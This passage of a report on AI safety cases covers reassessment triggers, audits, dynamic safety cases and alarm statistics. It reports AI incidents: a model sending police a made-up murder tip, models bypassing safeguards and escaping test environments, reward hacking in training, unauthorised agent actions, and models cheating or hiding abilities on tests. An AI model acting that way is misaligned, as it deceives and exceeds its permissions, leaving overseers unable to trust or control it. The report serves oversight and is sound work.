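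The EU's AI Act defines a *substantial modification* more exactly, but only for *high-risk* systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The term means a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Such a change requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets those requirements.

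All these rules are hard to apply because the developer has to know the effect of a change before deciding whether to test it. OpenAI expected the GPT-4o update of April 2025 to be fairly subtle. Nobody at xAI could have judged whether the restored lines in Grok's instructions were material, because nobody knew they were there. The Code partly addresses this by having developers run lighter tests at points they define in advance, for example by time, compute or stage of development.

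### Incidents

An incident can expose a failure that every earlier test missed. In August 2026, OpenAI tightened its monitoring and security after the evidence about Astra's hacking ability and a breach of the AI company Hugging Face's systems by an unreleased OpenAI model. A trigger based on elapsed time or a compute limit would not have prompted that response when it came. The US government's order on Fable 5 in June likewise followed a report of a jailbreak, although the model had not changed.

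After an incident, the law mostly requires developers to report it. SB 53 gives them 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to tell an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The RAISE Act allows 72 hours. Deadlines for an initial report under the EU's Code range from two days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, to 15 days for some other harms. A report alone does not show whether the safety case still holds. The Code goes further and can require a developer to update its assessment after a serious incident or near miss, including one that involved a similar model from another company.

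Incident triggers take effect only after something has gone wrong and been detected. Anthropic did not discover a January 2026 break-in by one of its models until August. A developer that keeps few logs will find fewer incidents, and one that describes a failure as an artefact of testing may not have to report it. SB 53, for example, counts a model's deception of its own developer as an incident only if it occurs outside tests designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The exclusion for tests makes sense because testers would otherwise have to report every test that succeeded in eliciting deception, but it leaves room for argument about whether failures like Mythos 5's attack on a real software project during an exercise should count.

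### Approving changes in advance

American medical regulation has the most developed alternative to judging each change after the developer has made it. Since 2022, US law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with a medical device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application. The FDA's guidance for AI software asks for three parts:

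- a description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make;
- a protocol for making them, covering the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and how users receive the update;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

Suppose a program finds lung tumours on scans from two makes of scanner. Its plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain it for a third make if it still finds at least 90% of tumours on a test set kept out of training. If the retrained program finds 88%, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan. If the manufacturer also wants the program to look for heart disease, the manufacturer needs a new application, because that changes what the device is for.

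The third part of the plan guards against bio-creep. Under the guidance, manufacturers should compare the device after each change with the device as it was before any of the changes, and consider the changes' cumulative effect.

The AI Act has a similar provision. If a high-risk system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the original assessment do not count as substantial modifications. The provision is much shorter than the FDA's guidance and does not explain how to show that a planned change will be safe.

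The FDA's scheme relies on several conditions that general-purpose models don't meet. A tumour detector has one intended use, whereas people use an assistant for tasks its developer never considered. Doctors can establish which scans show a tumour, but there is no agreed standard for judging whether an agent respected its user's wishes. Further training on code can change a model's behaviour in unrelated areas, while retraining the detector on images from a third scanner has fairly predictable effects. No regulator approves general-purpose models before release under a comparable plan, so developers have nobody to agree the pass marks with.

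Some parts of an AI product come closer to meeting these conditions. A classifier that screens requests for one kind of biological danger has a defined task, and experts can label a test set. Its developer could specify in advance how often it will retrain the classifier, on what data, and how many harmful requests the new version may miss. The test set would still need new attacks because, unlike tumours, people who want to evade the classifier adapt to it.

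### Auditors and embedded evaluators

For nearly every trigger described so far, the developer decides whether it has been met. Outside reviewers could make that decision more credible, but a review takes time. METR's review of the August 2026 report appeared on 5 November, 113 days after the date the report covered. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 during those 113 days, and it published the system card for the next model four days after the review appeared.

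Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend three rhythms for different parts of a company:

| Rhythm | What auditors would examine |
|---|---|
| Periodic deep assessment | Slow-moving matters, such as governance and safety culture |
| Review after an event | New releases, serious incidents and other major changes |
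| Continuous automated monitoring | Fast-moving matters, such as the behaviour of an API or changes to settings |

Each finding would state its assumptions and expire automatically when an important one no longer holds. This is better than a single audit date, since a finding about a company's culture may stay valid long after one about its system prompt has expired. Brundage and colleagues also define four levels of assurance. The first is the best current practice, and they recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The third and fourth are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

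Anthropic's policy requires outside review only when a Risk Report covers a model beyond the automated research threshold and its redactions keep readers from meaningfully judging its conclusions. Anthropic then shares a nearly complete version with reviewers within a week of sending the report to its board, and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. The reviewers may therefore publish after the company has acted. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees Anthropic, can also request a review, but according to Mowshowitz it did not for the August report.

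METR's reviews of both reports on automated research show why a second opinion is useful. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that the February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low.

Embedded evaluators work inside a company, so they can learn of a change while staff are still making it. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* set out a plan to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of the company's internal risk teams. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had such access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce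 and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

Embedded evaluators could notice changes that no written trigger covers, such as a safeguard that engineers have weakened without announcing it. But six people cannot examine every change at a company that updates its products weekly, and an agreed scope can exclude an important change. Neither arrangement gives the evaluators power to stop a release.

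Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed requiring developers to assess a new frontier model before training it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would also test the model, and regulators could block its training as well as its release. This would require an assessment before a dangerous model exists, but an assessment at that stage has to rely on forecasts instead of tests.

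### Version 2 under each rule

Applying these rules to version 2 of the hypothetical assistant shows how much they differ. Suppose the developer is large enough for every rule to apply, and wants to release version 2 six weeks after version 1's assessment. The further training used 5% as much computing power as the original training. Version 2 is somewhat better at programming and no better at biology. It also takes unauthorised actions in 0.3% of agent tasks, so claim C is false, but the developer has not measured this yet.

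| Rule | Is a new assessment due before release? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, 2025 | No | Effective compute has grown far less than fourfold, and six months have not passed |
| Anthropic's policy, 2026 | No | Version 2 is not significantly more capable; the next Risk Report covers it if it is still public |
| OpenAI's framework, 2025 | Probably not | The existing safeguards report already covers its hacking abilities |
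| Google DeepMind's framework, 2025 | Perhaps | The gain in programming might count as materially better performance |
| EU Code of Practice | Perhaps | It depends on whether the developer has grounds to doubt its earlier justification |
| AI Act, substantial modification | Only for a high-risk use | The change was unplanned and may affect compliance |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Depends on the developer's own definition | A substantial modification would require a new transparency report |
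| A plan like the FDA's | Yes, unless the plan included this training | If it did, version 2 would still have to pass the agreed tests |

Tracing the change through the safety case showed that three tests should be repeated before release. The company frameworks are less strict mainly because they focus on increases in capability, while version 2's problem is its behaviour. They also concern catastrophic harm, which most unauthorised actions would not cause. A developer could follow all of these frameworks and still release a version for which claim C is false.

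Under the EU's Code, whether a developer must reassess a model depends on what the developer knows. If it runs the agent tests and finds about 30 unauthorised actions in 10,000 tasks, it may have to reassess the model before release, provided that claim C is part of its case against a large-scale risk such as loss of control. If it skips the tests, it can argue that it had no reasonable grounds for doubt. The Code limits this incentive to skip the tests by requiring lighter ones, but those would need several thousand agent tasks to reveal the problem reliably.

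The answer also changes if the developer built the assistant on another company's model. The developer's 5% of extra training is far below the Commission's one-third limit, so the developer would not become the model's provider under the AI Act. The original provider would keep its duties for the model it released but might never learn that version 2 exists.

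## Updating a safety case automatically

Most of these rules rely on the developer to notice, between assessments, that a safety claim no longer holds. A *dynamic safety case* automates part of that work by linking claims to live measurements, so that a bad reading changes which claims the developer may rely on. Denney, Pai and Habli proposed the idea in 2015, and Denney and Pai's 2024 framework for aviation adds an estimate of how much accident risk has changed.

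### From measurement to action

For claim C of the hypothetical assistant, the loop would work like this:

1. Software logs the agent's tasks, and reviewers confirm which ones included an unauthorised action.
2. The indicator compares the number of confirmed actions with its threshold.
3. If the number is too high, the software changes the claim's status from *supported* to *withdrawn*.
4. The new status triggers an action that the developer chose in advance, such as restricting the agent's permissions.

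The developer must not rely on a withdrawn claim until someone restores it, even though the claim may turn out to be true. The software also follows Kelly and McDermid's rules to flag the claims that depend on the withdrawn claim. The action taken in response often creates a new version, and the loop starts again with little evidence about that version.

The comparison in step 2 is trivial to automate, but it is much harder to decide which readings should change a claim's status without a person's approval.

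### The taxiing aircraft

Denney and Pai's self-taxiing aircraft uses a camera and a neural network to find the centre line of the runway. The accident to prevent is the aircraft running off the side of the runway at dusk, in poor visibility and on a wet surface. Several protective measures, called *barriers*, are meant to keep a cause from leading to the accident. One barrier disconnects the neural network when it can no longer be trusted, for instance because something obscures the runway markings. Another is emergency braking.

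In development, the disconnection barrier failed in 8 of 32 flight tests. Denney and Pai describe its reliability with a *beta distribution*, whose parameters here are the numbers of successes and failures, 24 and 8. The best estimate is the share of successes, 24/32 or 0.75. They update the estimate by adding new successes and failures to these counts.

After the aircraft enters service, its operator wants to get more traffic through the runway and lets the network stay in control for longer before disconnecting it. By the original definition of a failure, the barrier then fails in 4 of 10 taxi operations. The new estimate is

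(24 + 6) / (32 + 10) = 30/42 ≈ 0.71

The four failures also suggest that the markings are obscured more often than the safety case assumed, so the estimated frequency rises from 10/200 (5%) to 14/210 (6.7%). A model of how causes and barriers combine uses both changes to recalculate the accident risk. Later, the operator lets the aircraft stray further from the centre line, which delays emergency braking and leaves that barrier about 96% reliable.

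| Stage | Overruns per 100,000 operations | Compared with the approved risk | Risk category |
|---|---|---|---|
| As approved | 1.6 | 1 | Low |
| Network disconnected later | 2.4 | 1.49 times | Low |
| Emergency braking also delayed | 24 | About 15 times | Breaches the safety target |

The category stays the same after the first increase because each category covers a range of probabilities. If a category spans a factor of ten, a risk at the bottom of the range could grow 1.49-fold five times and still be in the same category. Denney and Pai therefore track the ratio in the third column, and suggest fitting a line to its values over time to show how fast the risk is changing.

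The numbers are only illustrative. The approved risk of 1.6 in 100,000 already exceeds the limit of one in 100,000 that Denney and Pai derive for these conditions. They also count the other six operations as successes for the barrier, although they assume that the markings were obscured in only four of the ten. If the barrier was needed only in those four, it failed every time, and its estimated reliability should be 24/36, or 0.67.

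### Practical drift

Denney and Pai use the example to show *practical drift*, in which people gradually relax protective measures to improve performance and the lack of accidents hides the growing risk. Even at a rate of 24 overruns per 100,000 operations, there is a 79% chance that 1,000 operations will pass without one, in which case the operator would see a busier runway and no overruns. This drift can happen without anyone intending to weaken safety, and Denney and Pai compare it to keeping up with traffic that is moving faster than the speed limit.

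An AI developer could drift in the same way. It might relax a classifier that annoys programmers one month and let the agent delete files without asking the next. Each change looks justified because nothing went wrong after the last one. In the aircraft example, the best protection was that the operator kept counting failures by the original definition after relaxing the barrier. A developer that redefines "unauthorised action" whenever it grants a new permission won't see the drift in its figures.

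### When the system itself changes

Adding new results to old ones assumes that both describe the same system. This assumption is already doubtful in the aircraft example, because the 32 tests came from before the operator changed the barrier. The barrier worked in only 60% of operations after the change, but including the older tests raises the estimate to 71%.

A new AI version can make the distortion much worse. Suppose version 1 of the assistant took unauthorised actions in 10 of 10,000 tasks, and version 2 does so in 5 of its first 100. The combined rate is 15/10,100, or about 0.15%, so claim C still appears to hold. But version 2's own rate is 5%, and even the lower end of its 95% confidence interval, about 1.6%, is eight times the limit. A smaller increase would stay hidden for longer. If version 2's true rate were 0.3%, the combined rate would not reach 0.2% until version 2 had performed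 about 10,000 tasks and taken about 30 unauthorised actions.

The developer can *reset* the count, so that version 2 starts from zero, or *discount* the old results by giving each one only a fraction of its weight.

| Weight given to version 1's results | Estimated failure rate of version 2 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.15% |
| 10% | 0.55% |
| 1% | 2.6% |
| 0% (reset) | 5% |

The answer depends almost entirely on the weight, which does not come from a measurement. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) derives the weight from how confident an assessor is that the new situation is no worse than the old. In its example, a self-driving car that has driven safely in winter now has to drive in summer. Difficult scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving, which gives the assessor 90% confidence that summer is no worse.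 In that case, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure count as about 120 summer ones.

Additional old evidence also eventually adds little confidence. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the assessor can be 84.4% confident that the car fails in fewer than one scenario in 1,000. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this to 89.9%, but more winter driving adds little because it cannot show whether summer is worse. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues keep the car's software the same throughout and leave software updates to future work, so a developer cannot use their estimates of how much old evidence is worth for a retrained model.

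### Assuming the worst about an update

These figures come from *conservative Bayesian inference*, in which the assessor makes only a few statements about the failure rate, such as "I am 90% sure that the new version is no worse". The result is the most pessimistic one given by any probability distribution that fits those statements. Ordinary Bayesian inference starts from a complete distribution for the failure rate, which few assessors can justify.

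Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) applied the method to software updates in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*. They found that an assessment of the new version can be too optimistic even when the assessor is certain that it is no worse than the old one. This can happen when the assessor starts from the old version's distribution and updates it with the new version's test results, although doing so seems cautious.

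In an invented example, the old version's failure rate is equally likely to be one in 100 runs or one in 100,000. The new version completes 1,000 runs without a failure. A rate of one in 100 would almost never produce that result, so an assessor who starts from the old distribution concludes that the new version fails about once in 100,000 runs. But the update may have fixed only the worst faults, reducing a rate of one in 100 to one in 1,000. The new version would then be no worse than the old in either case, but a rate of one in 1,000 has a 37% chance of producing 1,000 runs without a failure. The expected failure rate would then be about 28 in 100,000, or 27 times the assessor's estimate.

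Any doubt that the update is at least as reliable as the old system also limits how low a failure rate testing can support. In an example where the old system fails about once in 1,000 demands, Littlewood and colleagues assume 90% confidence that its replacement is no worse. After 10,000 demands without a failure, the worst-case expected failure rate is 2.6 in 10,000, and no amount of further failure-free testing can bring it below about 1 in 10,000. With 99% confidence, that limit falls to about 1 in 100,000.

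These methods are hard to automate for AI. The calculations cover systems that have not yet failed, whereas version 1 of the assistant has failed 10 times. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) handles failures, but one of its worst-case calculations leaves confidence at zero after two failures, however many correct results follow. The right pessimistic assumption also depends on the question, because a worst case for one measure of safety can be optimistic for another (*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, 2020). For example, *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives separate worst cases for the chance that software will run without failure in the future.

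The larger obstacle is justifying the claim that the new version is no worse. Narrow training can change unrelated behaviour, so a developer would struggle to justify even 90% confidence in that claim before testing the new weights. Resetting the count is therefore the better default for any evidence that depends on a changed part. But known failures should carry over. If version 1 sometimes opened private folders, 100 clean tasks on version 2 do not show that the fault has gone.

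### False alarms

Automatic updates can also withdraw true claims from a safety case. Denney and Pai's indicator for the disconnection barrier allows at most 2 failures in 10 operations. A barrier exactly as reliable as the flight tests suggested would still exceed that limit about 47% of the time.

Even a good indicator causes trouble in large numbers. If a developer checks each release with 40 independent indicators, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is

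1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%

The indicators raise an average of two false alarms per release. Suppose 5 releases in 100 have a real fault, which the indicators always catch. About 83 of the 95 sound releases will also set off an alarm, so 94% of the releases with an alarm are sound, and staff will soon learn to dismiss the warnings.

A developer can reduce false alarms by setting stricter thresholds. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%, each indicator's chance has to fall to about 0.13%. The developer then needs roughly 2.4 times as many runs for the same statistical power. Retesting takes fewer runs because only the indicators that raised an alarm need more data. If an alarm counts only when a second test on fresh data confirms it, the chance of a false alarm per release falls from 87% to about 10%. However, if each test has an 80% chance of detecting a fault, the chance that both detect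 it is only 64%, so the second test should be larger. Indicators that the developer checks continuously need sequential tests.

In practice, indicators are rarely independent. If 15 of them use the same grader and all raise an alarm at the same time, the grader is the first thing to check. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026), a review of 44 studies, notes that poorly explained alerts contribute to alert fatigue. It describes a tool that maps causes and effects in a machine-learning system and traces an alarm to its likely source, such as a data-processing error or a seasonal change in users.

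### Late alarms

A late alarm can be worse than a false one, because the safety case shows a false claim as supported until the alarm arrives. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the model was carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions barred it from logging in or entering personal data, but not from submitting forms. The tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators.

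Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay unacceptable. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that when Anthropic found the tip, it stopped the automated test and added a validation step for future tests.

A count of known incidents in that test would have omitted the tip throughout August. If the hypothetical assistant handled 1,000 tasks a day and took an unauthorised action in 0.3% of them, there would be about 216 such actions in 72 days. A developer that changed its models weekly, as OpenAI did in early 2026, would have replaced the version about ten times before the first alarm.

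A developer can partly correct for incidents that are discovered late by recording both when each incident happened and when someone found it. If past records show that reviewers find only 40% of incidents within a month, 4 known incidents from the past month suggest a true total of about 10. Each reading also needs an expiry date. If results from the daily check for unscreened replies stop arriving, the software should treat the check as failed.

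Some monitors can act before harm occurs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. It blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier might still have missed the false tip, because that model was supposed to be using the web.

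### Matching the action to the reading

The action should depend on where the problem appears and on what the developer can fall back on.

| Reading | Action |
|---|---|
| A candidate version fails a test before release | Block the release |
| A new version fails in use, and the previous one still meets its claims | Roll back to the previous version |
| The failures involve one tool or one kind of task | Restrict that tool or task |
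| The result is close to the threshold, or the grader has changed | Retest on fresh data |
| The indicators conflict, or every available version fails | Ask a person |

Blocking a release is the easiest action to automate, since users keep what they already have. Rolling back is riskier because a new attack may work on the old version too, and software that reacts to every alarm could switch back and forth between two faulty versions. A simple safeguard is to allow one automatic rollback and require a person's approval for the next change.

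Anthropic has used several of these actions during training and testing. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* reports that the company undid three days of Claude Mythos Preview's training in February 2026 after seeing signs of reward hacking. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month and found that more than 10% of them had faults such as reward hacking and broken tasks. A rollback alone would have left those faults in place for the next model.

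### Which indicators may act alone

Few indicators are reliable enough to change a safety case without a person's involvement. The ranking below depends on how accurate an unfavorable reading is likely to be and whether the model or the developer could have distorted it.

| Indicator family | What it may do alone | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Checks of configuration and coverage, such as a count of unscreened replies | Withdraw a claim, or restore one that it withdrew | It can cover every case, and the model's behaviour does not affect it |
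| Safeguard tests on a fixed set of attacks | Withdraw a claim | The test is repeatable, but a pass may only show that the developer tuned the safeguard to those attacks |
| Capability tests | Withdraw an inability claim when the score is too high | A model can hide an ability more easily than it can fake one |
| Failures in use that a person has confirmed | Withdraw a claim | Few are false, but a low count may mean that reviewers missed some |
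| Behaviour tests with an automated grader | Open a review | Grader errors and evaluation awareness can change the rate |
| Unconfirmed jailbreaks, and signs that a supplier has changed its model | Open a review | They do not show whether the change matters for safety |
| Forecasts of rare failures, and general capability scores | Open a review | They can be wrong by a large factor or miss the relevant ability |
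| Interpretability measures | Inform | Their meaning may change with the weights |
| Refusal and hallucination rates over all traffic | Inform | They change when users ask different questions |

Configuration checks rank highest because they involve almost no statistics. A reply either passed through a classifier or did not. Once the developer closes the gap in screening and the count of unscreened replies returns to zero, software can restore the claim that every reply is screened. Someone has to search the unscreened replies before a claim that they were harmless can be restored.

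If a model cheats its way to a high score on a capability test, the software will withdraw the claim that the model lacks that capability, even though the claim is true. This mistake is acceptable because a person can read the transcripts and correct it.

Behaviour tests belong in the middle because a small change in the grader can raise the measured rate without anyone noticing. Once people have confirmed the flagged runs, a high count is reliable enough to justify withdrawing a claim.

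An indicator may act alone only if it also has enough data. Under this ranking, the main indicators for claims A, B and C could all withdraw their claims, but the indicator for claim C should use the larger sample of 30,000 tasks so that it seldom rejects a safe version.

### Why restoring a claim takes more evidence

Withdrawing a true claim usually costs a delay, while relying on a false one may cause harm. Let K be the cost of the delay, H the cost of the harm, and p the probability that the claim is false. Withdrawing the claim is worthwhile if p × H is greater than (1 − p) × K, which means that

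p > K / (K + H)

If the harm is 20 times as bad as the delay, the developer should withdraw the claim once the chance that it is false reaches 1 in 21, or about 5%. By the same rule, the developer should restore the claim only when it is at least 95% sure that the claim is true.

Withdrawing a claim also takes much less data than restoring it. If the true rate of unauthorised actions were at claim C's limit of 0.2%, two or more would occur in a sample of 100 tasks less than 2% of the time, so two failures are enough to withdraw the claim. Restoring it takes at least 1,500 tasks without a failure, because even a version that fails five times as often as version 1 would be expected to complete 100 tasks without one. A repair also creates a new version, so the developer cannot simply count failure-free tasks from before the failure towards the 1,500.

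Anthropic's response to its web incidents followed this pattern. In October 2026 it cut live internet access across its internal evaluations until it could establish that its safeguards and monitoring were reliable, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. Its new detection tools blocked all the reported cases in tests. This check is necessary, but it is weak evidence for restoring access because Anthropic already knew about those cases. A stronger condition would require the tools to catch all of 3,000 new and varied violations planted by testers, which would put an upper bound of about 0.1% on the miss rate for such violations.

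A developer can restore a claim in stages. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how this could work for a new type of aircraft. Flight tests cannot show that the whole fleet will be safe for decades, but they may be enough to show that a few aircraft will be safe for six months. If those aircraft fly without a failure, their record supports flying a larger fleet for the next six months. Similarly, if the assistant handles 150,000 tasks a day, a repaired version given 1% of them would handle 10,000 in about a week. But a developer that changes the model every week would have to start again just as the first stage ended.

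Quick withdrawal is not always the cautious choice. If a hospital relies on the assistant to check prescriptions, shutting it down could harm patients, and K may be as large as H. The software can still withdraw the claim immediately, but a person should decide whether to shut the assistant down.

### Tools and how far they go

AdvoCATE, Denney and Pai's tool, comes closest to updating a safety case automatically. It imports data from simulations or sensors, recalculates the indicators, and shows each one in green or red beside the claims, assumptions and barriers it concerns. The version they describe is preliminary. Its risk model uses only the best estimate of each barrier's reliability, so 30 successes in 42 operations count the same as 3,000 in 4,200. The framework also does not yet cover changes to the set of barriers. Denney and Pai expect to automate some updates to the safety case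 and assign others to people.

Lee and colleagues at CSIRO propose a similar tool for AI. Their safety case builder would update the case after every round of design or testing, a separate validator would let regulators check the evidence, and a registry would store the approved versions. The system is a proposal, so there is no record yet of how often its updates would be wrong.

Ordinary software for running machine-learning systems already automates parts of the loop. Nirujan and colleagues describe policy engines that turn requirements into machine-checkable rules and block updates that break them. Other tools store a digital fingerprint of the data, settings and weights so that any unrecorded change can be detected. One security system detected changes in its incoming data within 18 seconds while handling 2,300 requests per second. That is fast enough for an automatic response, but a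 change in the data is not in itself a safety failure.

The review found that few studies had tested such tools in long-term real use, and that tools rarely joined live signals, version records and human responsibility into a closed loop. The two screeners often disagreed about which studies qualified, so the exact selection is somewhat arbitrary. Anthropic's classifier shows that a frontier developer can already automate an urgent response. But it responds to a single dangerous action, and someone still has to work out which safety claims that action puts in doubt.
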